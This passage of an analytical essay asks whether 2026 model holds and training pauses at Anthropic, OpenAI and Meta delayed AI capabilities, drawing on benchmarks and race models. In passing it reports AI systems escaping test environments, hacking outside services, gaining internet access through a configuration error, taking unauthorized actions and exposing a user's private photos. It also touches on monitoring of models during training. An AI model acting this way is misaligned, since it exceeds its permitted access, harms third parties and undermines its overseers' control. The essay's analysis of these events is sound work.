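Anthropic withheld general access to the model, which denied rivals outputs they could have used for distillation. It also kept the training method secret. In *Claude Mythos #3*, Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, quotes the company's statement that human researchers had made the advances behind the model and that the details were too sensitive to publish. Mowshowitz infers that Anthropic had worked out how to train a larger model usefully.

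But the announcement showed every rival that such a model could be built. Anthropic published benchmark scores, a system card of more than 240 pages and examples of what the model had done, such as finding a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Anthropic could hardly have stayed silent, because more than 50 organisations had to know about the model to use it, and the leak had already revealed its existence.

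Some of those organisations were also competitors. Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA, which received access as launch partners, develop their own language models. Anthropic's terms limited them to cybersecurity work, which ruled out distillation, but they could still judge for themselves how good the model was.

In *Claude Mythos*, Mowshowitz considers Mythos the first model since GPT-2 that its developer initially kept from the public entirely. He says OpenAI worried only in general terms about what GPT-2 might do, whereas Anthropic feared a specific harm, that attacks on most of the world's software would suddenly become available.

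### The British tests

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested both labs' models on a simulated 32-step attack against a company's computer network, which it estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. The simulated network had no active defenders, so the result does not show that the model could break into a well-protected company.

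AISI first reported on GPT-5.5 on 30 April. According to Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026), the model finished the attack in 2 of 10 attempts. Two more weeks of testing and a newer version of Mythos Preview changed the results, and AISI reports the later ones in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*

| Model | AISI's report | Attempts that finished all 32 steps |
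|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, earlier version | April | 3 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | 30 April | 2 of 10 |
| Mythos Preview, newer version | May | 6 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | May | 3 of 10 |

Ten attempts are too few to rank the models with much confidence, since two equally capable models could easily differ by three successes. But the newer Mythos Preview also finished a second simulated attack in 3 of 10 attempts, and no other model had finished it.

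Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combines about 15 tests, most of which measure how well a model can write exploits (code that takes advantage of a known flaw). The version of Mythos Preview that Anthropic gave its partners in April was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90 percent confidence interval of three to 13 months). GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead (interval of one to five). Epoch AI explains that many people thought the two models were equal because they had seen results for an earlier, weaker version of Mythos Preview.

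By these estimates, GPT-5.5 was three to four months of normal progress behind the April version, after allowing for the 16 days between the two dates. The intervals overlap, so the true gap could be much smaller.

### Whether GPT-5.5 was a response

OpenAI released GPT-5.5 on 23 April, four weeks after the leak and 16 days after the announcement. That is too little time to train a frontier model. Meta's project to copy GPT-3, a much simpler model, took about 78 days, and Anthropic needed six weeks to get from an early working version of Mythos Preview to the announcement. Even if OpenAI had heard of Mythos on the day Anthropic's staff began using it, OpenAI would have had only 58 days before releasing GPT-5.5.

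OpenAI had also built GPT-5.5 on a new base model. Big Technology's *Anthropic's Mythos is Here. Is OpenAI's Spud Next?*, published the week after the Mythos announcement, reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had recently described the coming model as "a new pre-train". A new base model requires repeating the long pretraining stage, so OpenAI must have started that work well before the leak.

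In the last few weeks before releasing GPT-5.5, OpenAI could still have responded to Anthropic's announcement by timing the release around Mythos or adding some training on security tasks. But late training probably doesn't explain much of GPT-5.5's hacking ability. The Decoder reports that AISI sees such ability increasingly as a by-product of general improvements in programming and autonomy. OpenAI's earlier models were also improving at security tasks before the announcement. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports average scores on AISI's expert-level tasks of 52 percent for GPT-5.4, 71 percent for GPT-5.5 and 69 percent for Mythos Preview.

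OpenAI reached roughly the level of the earlier Mythos Preview without needing Anthropic to prove it was possible. It could complete the 32-step attack independently by 23 April at the latest. If Anthropic's February version could already do this, then without Mythos the capability would have arrived at most two months later. This is the strongest evidence yet that the replacement view holds for two rich labs that are close together. It is clearer than the o1 case, where DeepSeek had ten weeks to react.

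The result applies to one capability at one level. OpenAI had not matched the April version of Mythos Preview and would have needed longer to do so alone. No one can tell how much longer from the dates of its later models, because by then OpenAI knew what Anthropic had achieved.

OpenAI and Anthropic had also watched each other's products for years, so how quickly OpenAI produced GPT-5.5 doesn't show how fast it would have advanced if Anthropic had stopped a year or two earlier.

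It is also unclear whether OpenAI had been a follower for long. According to Mowshowitz, the writer Ramez Naam compared the labs on a general capability index and concluded that Mythos had moved Claude from well below OpenAI's models to narrowly above them. The researcher Ryan Greenblatt questioned whether the comparison was meaningful. If Naam is right, it is less surprising that OpenAI caught up quickly, because a lab that recently led on that index has its own research programme and doesn't depend on the new leader as Gan's weak follower does.

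### Amodei's estimate of the cost

On 21 October Amodei defended Anthropic's record in a post on X. He was replying to Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI, who had criticised the company over a draft AI safety bill. The post lists nine decisions that Amodei considered commercially costly but good for safety, including keeping Mythos-class models from general release between February and June (Constantin, 2026, *"I take responsibility": Amodei defends Anthropic's race to the top*). Of that decision he wrote, "We likely sacrificed a significant chunk of a several-month model lead."

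In the passage Constantin quotes, Amodei did not say how long the lead was or how much of it Anthropic lost. The estimate of three to four months derived from Epoch AI's figures is consistent with a "several-month" lead. But holding back a release doesn't by itself make a lab's best model worse relative to its rivals' best. Anthropic mainly gave up time as the only company selling a model of that class. By the time customers could buy Fable 5, OpenAI had been selling GPT-5.5 for almost seven weeks.

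Amodei's later wording fits this better. In his 30 November essay, he linked to the October post and wrote that Anthropic had at many points given up revenue or "substantial chunks of our commercial lead" (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*).

Some critics doubt that the hold was much of a sacrifice. Tech Trenches, a software developer's blog, dismisses the October claim as a defensive post months after the fact. It points out that Anthropic's warnings in 2026 repeatedly came close to product launches or fundraising, but admits having no proof that anyone planned the timing. Big Technology asks whether the talk of danger was marketing, or a cover for lacking the computing power to offer the model publicly. If Anthropic did lack the computing power, it gave up less than Amodei suggested, because it could not have served many more customers anyway.

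None of these critics has direct evidence about Anthropic's motives, and their weakest claim is that the danger was invented. Epoch AI concluded that Mythos Preview was clearly a large advance in writing exploits. It was less sure that the model was as large an advance in finding flaws, because Project Glasswing also paid for far more searching than before. In curl, which is heavily checked software, Mythos Preview found one minor genuine flaw, and the maintainers saw no sign that it was better than earlier tools.

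Mowshowitz accepted Anthropic's account in April, partly because its partners would soon have exposed a bluff. By December he had a mixed view of the company's record, writing that it sometimes does the right thing even when that hurts it in the near term, sometimes doesn't, and sometimes has little choice. Amodei's claim that the hold had a cost is believable, but outsiders can't check the size of that cost unless Anthropic shows how much computing power it had available in April and what it expected to earn from an earlier release.

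### What the hold delayed

The hold delayed public access to a Mythos-class model by at most 15 weeks. Its effect on access to hacking ability was much weaker after 23 April. Willison (2026) pointed out that GPT-5.5 was comparable to Mythos but already available to everyone, and Axios wrote that defenders' head start was disappearing faster than expected. Defenders still had the stronger model for writing exploits, which helped them confirm which flaws were real.

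They appear to have used the time. Epoch AI found that the number of serious flaws disclosed by 21 notable organisations was 142 percent above the 2025 level in April and 262 percent above it in May. Older models with the same spending would probably have produced some of this increase.

The hold also delayed distillation, since until June only the selected organisations were supposed to have access. However, Tech Trenches reports that an unauthorised group gained access to Mythos on the day of the announcement. Anthropic kept trying to slow diffusion after the general hold ended. It released Fable 5 with filters that detect attempts at distillation and requests for help with building frontier models. It said it did not want to speed up developers whose models might be as risky as its own but have weaker safeguards.

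The hold had no obvious effect on Chinese labs. Constantin reports that Anthropic said in October that GLM-5.3, a model from China's Z.ai, nearly matched Mythos at exploiting software flaws. That was about seven months after Anthropic's staff first used Mythos Preview, the same as the average Chinese lag on Epoch AI's general index. Z.ai might have got there sooner with unrestricted access to Mythos, but the dates don't suggest that the hold slowed it by much.

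The hold almost certainly did not change when the model's capabilities arrived, because Anthropic had already trained it. It probably did little to delay the next capability either. Anthropic's staff kept using Mythos Preview for research throughout the hold, and the company had a stronger successor ready by June. Lost revenue could have slowed later work slightly, but serving fewer customers may have left more chips for research.

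## The training pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic in late 2026

Anthropic had already trained Mythos Preview when it held the model back. Later in 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic interrupted or postponed training itself, which can delay new capabilities. OpenAI paused some training for two weeks in the summer and again for 11 days in September, and Anthropic put off its next pretraining run by at least six weeks. Google released four models between the end of September and the middle of November.

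### OpenAI's summer and autumn pauses

In July, OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face and four other services. OpenAI immediately stopped running its most advanced models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or reach the internet. It then resumed this work in stages under stricter controls. On 7 August, it concluded that Astra, a model it was preparing for release, might have reached the "critical" level of hacking ability defined in its safety policy.

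On 18 August, OpenAI disclosed in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold, as was a significant amount of other work on Astra. Smaller-scale training and testing continued, and OpenAI moved safety research to its more secure systems first. Other research and work on customer products also continued, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August, according to its September post *Path to Astra*, and began releasing GPT-6 Astra to selected customers six days later.

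OpenAI wrote that meeting the new security standards had "incurred great cost and delays to frontier research". Its president, Greg Brockman, said the company had paused a quarter of its production engineering projects during the security work, according to Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover*. The pause suggests a serious effort, but it is a poor guide to how late the next model will be, because production engineers mostly don't train new models.

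Some of the new rules will outlast the pause. OpenAI now monitors its most capable models whenever they use tools in training, and estimates that this adds roughly 20 percent to the computing power those activities need. If all of a lab's research carried that overhead, a fixed supply of chips would do five sixths as much work. On Gan's assumption that quadrupling computing power doubles the pace of research, a year's work would then take about five weeks longer. The actual delay is smaller because OpenAI monitors only part of its research this way, but over a year or two it could still exceed the delay from the two-week pause.

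The second pause began on 20 September, after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. OpenAI stopped training its most capable models and had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments, as The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports. The agents found previously unknown flaws, which OpenAI fixed. It resumed reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models on 1 October, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. This pause also covered internal use, so OpenAI's researchers temporarily lost their best tools for building the next model.

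During the second pause, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release publicly in October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within the limits OpenAI set for it. OpenAI had already trained the model, so shelving it could not delay the development of its capabilities. Shelving it may not have delayed public access for long either, since GPT-6.2 Astra was near the top of a public ranking by 18 November.

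Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, described the policy in September as moving more slowly than the company could. He said pacing did "not mean 'stopping'", according to The Free Press Journal's *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'*. OpenAI had also begun writing a safety case, a documented argument that the work is safe, before any reinforcement learning run that it expected to improve a model substantially.

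### Anthropic's delay and the 14-day wait

Anthropic did not follow OpenAI's example at first. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that Anthropic said in August that its safeguards prevented behaviour that might require such a pause. Two weeks later, Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reported that the company had paused parts of its work after incidents of its own and since resumed most of it.

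Anthropic decided separately to delay pretraining, and first disclosed the delay on 26 October in the prospectus for its share sale. According to Tech Trenches, the prospectus said Anthropic had recently chosen to delay a new base model "for more than a month" to protect its weights from theft. In his essay of 30 November, Dario Amodei said the run would now start in January and gave a second reason for the delay, to improve the model's alignment. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that no security incident prompted the delay. Anthropic will postpone the run further if it is not satisfied with its progress by January.

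Anthropic also transferred several dozen technical staff to safety and related work over a few months, mostly from the teams responsible for reinforcement learning, pretraining and running its models, and is transferring more than 100 others, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026). The six-week figure for the pretraining delay does not include the effect of these transfers. If the transferred staff stay in their new jobs, Anthropic's capabilities work could remain slower after pretraining starts.

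Anthropic is also holding back finished models until it can detect misuse more reliably. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) describes a hold on the general release of new frontier models, while Tech Trenches says the hold covers only some newer models. Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, three weeks before Amodei's essay, so customers already had its recent work.

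The most unusual measure requires Anthropic's staff to wait 14 days after the company finishes training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research aimed at making future models more capable. During that time, they may use it for safety and security research once Anthropic has confirmed that it is safe to run internally. Amodei called the rule an experiment and a first step towards a legal speed limit. He wanted to give people time to study a new model before using it to build another. In February, Anthropic had let its staff use an early version of Mythos Preview after only 24 hours of checks.

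The wait will usually delay the next model by less than 14 days, because researchers can keep working with the previous model. Suppose research goes s times as fast with the new model as with the old one. Researchers with the new model could then do 14 days' worth of the old work in 14/s days, so the wait costs them

delay = 14 × (1 − 1/s) days

The delay is about three days if the new model makes research 25 percent faster, and a week if it doubles the speed. It approaches the full 14 days only when the new model can do research that is almost impossible with the old one. The rule therefore causes little delay now and more as AI does more of the research, which fits its purpose of slowing models that build their own successors.

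Tech Trenches objects that Anthropic alone decides which work counts as safety research, and that Amodei's essay mentions nobody who will check the 14 days or publish a record of which jobs used the new model. Anthropic might still follow the rule carefully, but work that makes a model more reliable often makes it both safer and more capable, so the company will have to decide many such cases itself.

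### Google's four models

In mid-August Google looked like a trailing lab. *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?* (Siegler, 2026) said that the frontier seemed "sort of paused" and that Google, which had led by some measures not long before, had fallen behind again. On 30 September, the day before OpenAI resumed training, Google announced Gemini 4 Argon with restricted access. Three more models followed. Republic World's *Google Unveils Gemini 4 Neon AI Model* describes Carbon as the flagship, Hydrogen as the fast and cheap version, and Neon, released on 18 November, as the model between them.

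Gemini 4 Neon scored 61 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, not the 62 sometimes reported. Artificial Analysis' *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026) ranks it third, behind GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, and Google's *Introducing Gemini 4 Neon* gives the same score and rank. The reported score of 59 for Claude Opus 5.5 comes from a comparison that Google published. Artificial Analysis had given the model 58 in September.

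Google did better on a separate index of programming agents, where Neon scored 59 and both Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 scored 58. Neon's cost per task was a little over half of Opus 5.5's. Google claimed first place, though Artificial Analysis described the three scores as in line with one another.

Google released four Gemini 4 models in seven weeks, but its best model improved less than that pace suggests. Much of the difference between the four is in speed and price. Neon, for example, scored one point more than Carbon and cost about 17 percent less per task.

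### Whether Google was responding

Google could not have built Gemini 4 in response to the pauses. Only 43 days passed between OpenAI's announcement on 18 August and the announcement of Argon, and a lab needs months to plan and train a new generation of models. Anthropic disclosed its delay nearly four weeks after the Argon announcement. Google may still have moved a release date or given a team more chips when it saw its rivals slow down.

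That is consistent with the replacement view, which requires only that a rival keep training. If Google was on schedule to reach the frontier in early 2027 whatever the others did, a pause by OpenAI or Anthropic could change which company gets there first without changing the date by much.

The dates make it more plausible that Google learned from earlier models. As a partner in Project Glasswing, Google had access to Mythos Preview from April, nearly six months before Argon. DeepMind, now part of Google, finished its own model seven months after the GPT-3 paper. Even if Google did not copy Mythos, its managers could see from it that a larger model was worth paying for. A budget or training plan for Gemini 4 from before April would show that Google did not need this encouragement.

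Google also had its own reasons to go faster. Logan Kilpatrick of Google said in September that the company was "seeing all these early signs of recursive self-improvement", meaning that its models were helping to build better ones. He was promoting Google's products, and the remark doesn't show how much the models helped. But a lab with large computing resources, a long record of research and useful AI assistants is unlikely to resemble the weak follower in Gan's calibration. Gemini 4 probably came mostly from Google's own programme, with an unknown amount of help from what Google had seen of its rivals.

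Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, argues that a leading company can do more to spread good safety practices, but concedes that "being ahead also accelerates the field". The concession is notable because he runs Anthropic, one of the leading labs, and defends its decision to compete at the frontier in the same essay. He does not estimate the size of the effect.

If Amodei is right about safety practices, a leader's restraint could also delay a capability by persuading rivals to hold back. The evidence from 2026 is mixed. Anthropic publicly distinguished itself from OpenAI in August and announced its own delay in the autumn, but the reason given in the prospectus was the risk of theft, not OpenAI's example. Google kept releasing models throughout.

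### The size of the effect on a capability index

The pauses were so short that their effect would be hard to detect with any metric of AI progress. On Epoch AI's index of general capability, the frontier has risen by about 15 points a year since 2024. The table converts the delay from each measure into points at that rate, assuming that the frontier is delayed by the same number of days.

| Measure | Length | Equivalent on Epoch AI's index |
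|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's summer pause in reinforcement learning | 14 days | 0.6 points |
| OpenAI's September pause | 11 days | 0.5 points |
| Anthropic's delay to pretraining | 6 weeks | 1.7 points |
| Anthropic's wait before using a new model | at most 14 days per model | at most 0.6 points |

Epoch AI listed o1 at 142.3 in one edition of its index and 142.7 in another, so OpenAI's pauses amount to little more than a routine revision in index points. Anthropic's delay is larger, but in July 2025 the best models from xAI, OpenAI and Google were within 1.2 points of each other, and the differences were within the margin of error. An outsider could not reliably tell whether the frontier was six weeks late or on time.

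Progress may now be faster than the index suggests, which would make six weeks a larger gain. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spent 11 weeks inside Anthropic and estimated that the company's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. If the whole index were rising at twice its usual rate, six weeks would add about 3.5 points, a difference that would be easier to see. However, METR measured a narrower kind of task at a single company, and Epoch AI's figures show no such speedup.

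The frontier also advances in steps, when a lab releases a new best model. If that happens every two months, each step is about 2.5 points, more than the effect of Anthropic's whole delay. It is therefore normal for the score to stay flat for six weeks even when every lab is working at full speed.

Scores from 2026 could not have shown the effect of Anthropic's delay. Even without the delay, the company would not have started pretraining until November, and the finished model would have reached customers months later. Neon's rank on 18 November reflects models that the three companies had trained well before that date.

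### What outsiders cannot check

Research continued during the pauses, so the true delay is shorter than the announced one, though outsiders cannot tell by how much. Amodei expected this in Anthropic's case. A lab that starts pretraining in January can use what it learned in November and December, and OpenAI's smaller training runs may also have made its postponed run better or faster.

Unreleased models add to the uncertainty. OpenAI had a model more powerful than Astra in September, and Google may have had one more powerful than Neon in November. Public rankings compare only released models, so a lab that delays a release can look slower than it is. A pause in training might not affect a lab's published scores for many months.

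The original schedule is just as hard to verify. Tech Trenches notes that nobody outside Anthropic saw the November date or will see the day that pretraining begins. The author still believes the company changed its schedule, since a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. That inference is reasonable, but the delay might have other causes. Siegler mentions that cynics attributed the summer's slowdown to a shortage of computing power or a wish to cut spending before selling shares. If Anthropic would not have had enough chips in November anyway, its restraint delayed the model by less than six weeks.

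Anthropic's shares rose by 15.9 percent on the day of Amodei's essay, according to the Associated Press. The rise suggests that investors did not regard a six-week delay as a serious loss, but the evidence is inconclusive. The delay had been public since October, and some funds had to buy the shares because Anthropic was joining widely followed indexes at the close of trading that day.

Better measurement would do little to settle the dispute between the replacement view and the learning view, because the pauses are shorter than many of the leads Amodei describes. If Anthropic is two months ahead of every other lab, a six-week pause delays the arrival date by six weeks on both views, because no other lab overtakes it in that time. If Anthropic is one month ahead, the delay is about four weeks on the replacement view and up to six on the learning view. The difference is less than two weeks,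 or about half a point on Epoch AI's index. If another lab is already ahead of Anthropic, there is no direct delay on either view.

### Two readings and the evidence from 2027

OpenAI and Anthropic may have given up the lead to Google, which carried on while they secured their systems. Or they may have stayed ahead, with the frontier moving later than it otherwise would have. The November 2026 rankings slightly favour the second interpretation, since Google was third on the Artificial Analysis index and only level on programming. But those rankings predate any effect of Anthropic's delay. Both interpretations could also be true, since Google could take the lead in 2027 and still reach a capability later than Anthropic would have without its delay.

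The most informative comparison will come when Anthropic releases the model whose pretraining it postponed. If that model is clearly better than any other available, no rival released an equivalent during the delay, and the frontier was probably set back by most of the time Anthropic actually lost. If a Google model has already reached the same level, Google made up for at least part of the delay. This comparison doesn't depend on a trend line or the original schedule, but it could mislead if another lab has a stronger model it hasn't released.

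Top scores would also help if the change is large. GPT-6 Astra scored 167 on Epoch AI's index in September 2026, so at 15 points a year the frontier should reach about 178 by June 2027. A Google model at that level would support the view that other labs replaced the ones that slowed down. A best score of 173 would put the frontier four months behind the trend. Pauses of a few weeks could hardly explain that delay by themselves, so a score that low would suggest either that followers had slowed down too or that something unrelated, such as a chip shortage, was holding everyone back.

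If Google takes the lead, how fast it improves afterwards will be evidence of how much it had been learning from the other labs. In Gan's model, a follower slows down as it catches up because it has less left to copy. If Google led for six months and kept improving at its old rate, it would be a strong example of an independent competitor. If it drew level and then slowed without pausing its own training, it would look more like a lab that had depended on its rivals.

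Company records could show the length of the delays more directly. Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators, outsiders who have access similar to an employee's. They could confirm when it had planned to begin pretraining and when it did. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on the same day as Amodei's essay, committed the company to publishing its progress in perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. A continuous record might show an interruption of a few weeks that a general index would miss. But perplexity mainly tracks pretraining, and OpenAI's summer pause applied to reinforcement learning, so even such a record may show little sign of it.

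## What restraint by a trailing lab can change

Meta was behind the leading labs in April 2026, when it postponed the launch of Muse, an AI agent that can send emails, book travel and make payments for its user. Vishal Shah, Meta's vice president of AI products, said the company wanted to make it more secure, according to Arab News' *Meta launches Muse AI agent in US*. Meta launched Muse in the United States about five months later, on 8 September. That week, employees testing it were still reporting serious flaws. In one case, an agent got around its restrictions and exposed someone's private photos.

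A week after the launch, Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, cited the delay as an example of a lab taking responsibility for its own pace. Muse is an application that runs on a model called Muse Spark 1.3, according to Asianet Newsable's *META Launches Personal AI Assistant Designed To Handle Everyday Tasks*, although ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026) called Muse itself an advanced AI model. Meta had released the first Muse Spark model on 8 April and an upgrade, described in its *Introducing Muse Spark 1.1*, on 9 July. The delay therefore held back a product while Meta kept training and releasing models.

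Meta's Muse Spark scored 154.6 on Epoch AI's index of general capability in April. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro, then the best public model on the index, had 157.9. OpenAI had reached 154.7 with GPT-5.2 Pro in December, so Meta was about four months behind, although the margin of error on its score is larger than the gap.

The delay had no visible effect on the frontier. Between GPT-5.4 Pro in March and GPT-6 Astra in September, the best score rose by about nine points, slightly faster than the usual 15 points a year. This is a weak test of whether a trailing lab's restraint matters, because Meta never restrained its training. A trailing lab could still affect the arrival date if it changes what the leader does or is about to become the leader itself.

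### How a rival's pace limits the leader

A leader may be willing to pause only while its rivals are far enough behind. Anthropic moved towards this position when it rewrote its safety policy in February 2026. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the company had previously committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put the required safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability.

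Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company plans to do regardless of its rivals from stricter recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic wrote that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It feared that if a careful developer paused while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", but added that this had not happened yet. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

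The earlier commitment was also less firm than it looked. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post by an Anthropic employee who took significant responsibility for the change, notes that the company had always reserved the right to drop key commitments if other developers didn't follow similar ones.

If the leader makes its pause depend on its lead, a slower second lab can make that pause possible. Suppose that Lab A is three months ahead of Lab B and will pause only while it is at least six months ahead:

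length of A's pause = A's current lead + B's delay − the lead A insists on keeping

If B delays by two months, A is five months ahead and keeps going. If B delays by five months, A is eight months ahead and can pause for two. B's restraint then delays the arrival date by two months, even though B was never going to arrive first. In Gan's model, however, a follower that falls further behind has more to learn from the leader, so B would gradually return to its old distance behind A, and A would have less time to pause.

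The leader's lead also does not grow if only one of two equally close rivals slows down. In the autumn of 2026, OpenAI and Google were at least as close to Anthropic as Meta was, so a longer delay by Meta would not have increased Anthropic's lead over its nearest competitor.

Anthropic does not seem to need a large lead to pause briefly. When it postponed pretraining by at least six weeks in November, its best public model was behind GPT-6.2 Astra on the Artificial Analysis index. It can also choose to do more than its written commitments require. A trailing lab's restraint is therefore more likely to matter for a pause of many months, which would be a greater sacrifice for the leader.

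Anthropic also promised to follow its own recommendations for the industry when it could be confident that other relevant developers were doing the same, and this promise was still in its policy in August 2026. A trailing lab can help meet that condition by adopting the same safeguards, even if it doesn't slow down, but Anthropic has to be able to see that it has done so. Meta's public position makes such confidence harder. *Meta’s Muse models reach the AI frontier* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Zuckerberg again rejected a coordinated slowdown in October.

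Muse is some evidence that a trailing lab can pressure a leader. According to Forlini, its success forced OpenAI to unveil a rival product, Dots, about three weeks after Muse launched. OpenAI could hardly have built Dots in three weeks, so Meta probably influenced the timing of the announcement at most. If Meta had launched Muse in April, OpenAI might have hurried in the spring instead. But pressure to announce a product is not evidence that Meta's pace affects how fast OpenAI trains its models.

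### What race models predict

Gan's model of a halted leader leaves out any reaction to the follower. Other models include such reactions, and they give different answers.

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2016) models a race in which labs can trade safety for speed. Each lab has a fixed capability and chooses its level of precaution once, from 0 to 1. The lab with the highest capability minus precaution wins the race, and its AI is safe with a probability equal to its level of precaution.

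Suppose two labs each know the other's capability and get nothing if the other wins. The follower then has no reason to take precautions and takes none. To stay ahead, the leader can take precautions only up to the size of its lead. With a lead of 0.2, the chance of disaster is 80 percent. If the follower were slower and the lead were 0.4, the leader would take more precautions because the follower would be less of a threat, and the chance of disaster would be 60 percent. Precautions slow the leader down, so it would probably also finish later, but the model doesn't include timing.

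Research on patent races suggests another reason to care about the trailing lab. In 1983 the economist Jennifer Reinganum showed that a challenger can have more to gain from an innovation than the dominant firm. If the dominant firm earns 10 a year and a better product would earn 15, launching it brings the firm only 5 more, because the new product replaces the old one. A challenger with no sales would gain 15. Josh Lerner later found that disk drive makers behind the leader in storage density also tended to innovate more.

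If this were true of AI, a challenger would be more likely to make the next advance, and its restraint could matter more than the leader's. But the comparison is poor, because a leading AI model soon loses its place, leaving the leader little secure income to protect, and both OpenAI and Anthropic replace their best models every few months. In other patent-race models, firms that fall far behind become discouraged, so the result is most relevant to a challenger close to the leader.

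*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that advance at the same speed until each decides to stop permanently. As long as either continues, a disaster could end both firms' profits. The risk of disaster depends only on how advanced the leading firm is. If that risk is high enough compared with the profits from advancing, each firm prefers to stop if and only if the other does.

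A firm whose rival has stopped keeps advancing until the percentage gain in profit from doing so no longer exceeds the risk of disaster. Fudenberg and Koh assume that this percentage gain is never larger, and may be smaller, when the rival is less advanced. So if one firm stops early and becomes the follower, the other may stop earlier too.

The size of the effect can be calculated for a simple case, which the paper does not report. Let x be the leader's level and y the level at which the follower stopped. The firms share a fixed market, and the leader's share is 1 / (1 + e^(y − x)). The risk of disaster per unit of time is 0.1x. The leader then stops when

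1 / (1 + e^(x − y)) = 0.1x

| Level at which the follower stops | Level at which the leader stops |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.6 |
| 1 | 2.2 |
| 3 | 3.6 |
| 5 | 5.0 |

In this case, two rational firms would reach at most level 5 if each could immediately see the other stop. If the follower stops at 3, the leader goes only to 3.6. The follower's restraint lowers the highest level either firm reaches, although the follower's own level never directly affects the risk.

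The leader has to see that the follower has stopped. Fudenberg and Koh find that when firms learn this very slowly, both may race until disaster. Meta's delay could not have had this kind of effect on the leader, because it was temporary and did not apply to training. Shah and Zuckerberg also described it only after it had ended.

The result also depends on how firms earn their profits. If a rival's progress reduces the leader's profit by the same percentage however advanced the leader is, the follower doesn't affect the leader's percentage gain from advancing, so the leader stops at the same level whatever the follower does.

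In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh use profits of this second kind but let firms slow down, pause and resume. Disaster becomes possible when the leader gets ahead of safety research, which advances at a steady rate. If the danger is low, both firms race. If it is high enough, then in one equilibrium the leader goes a chosen distance beyond safety research and pauses until safety research or the follower catches up. The follower races until it catches up, because its progress increases its own profit without adding to the danger.

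A follower in this equilibrium therefore has no reason to hold back. But suppose it did, and the leader kept to the same rule. If the leader pauses three units beyond safety research, which advances by half a unit a month, safety research catches up in six months. A follower two units behind the leader and moving at a quarter of a unit a month would need eight months to draw level, so the leader's pause would last the full six. A follower racing at one unit a month would draw level in two. The firms would then pause together if they were not too far beyond safety research, and the follower's speed would have made no difference to the frontier. If they were too far beyond it, they would start racing again.

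The effect of a follower's restraint on the leader depends largely on whether the follower's progress makes the leader's next advance more valuable. It probably does when customers compare models and pay for the better one. A leader with a comfortable lead might then slow down if its closest rival did. But in Gan's model of competing labs, restraint by one lab can lead the others to speed up if the commercial prize is small enough. The models show that a follower's restraint could affect the leader, but not how large the effect would be for real AI labs.

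### When today's follower is about to lead

The lead on Epoch AI's index changed hands 17 times between February 2024, when Claude 3 Opus overtook GPT-4, and June 2026. According to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*, the median model led for about seven weeks. GPT-4 had led for about a year, and o1's lead, the second longest, lasted just over three months.

The seven-week figure is for each model, and a lab often takes first place from its own earlier model. That figure therefore doesn't mean that almost any lab near the top is likely to lead soon. The table uses Epoch AI's scores to show which models set a new record from August 2025 onwards.

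| Model | Lab | Release | Score | Days in first place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | OpenAI | 7 August 2025 | 150.0 | 61 |
| GPT-5 Pro | OpenAI | 7 October 2025 | 150.5 | 42 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Google | 18 November 2025 | 153.4 | 23 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | OpenAI | 11 December 2025 | 154.7 | 56 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | OpenAI | 5 February 2026 | 155.9 | 28 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | OpenAI | 5 March 2026 | 157.9 | 49 |
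| GPT-5.5 Pro | OpenAI | 23 April 2026 | 161.3 | still first in mid-June |

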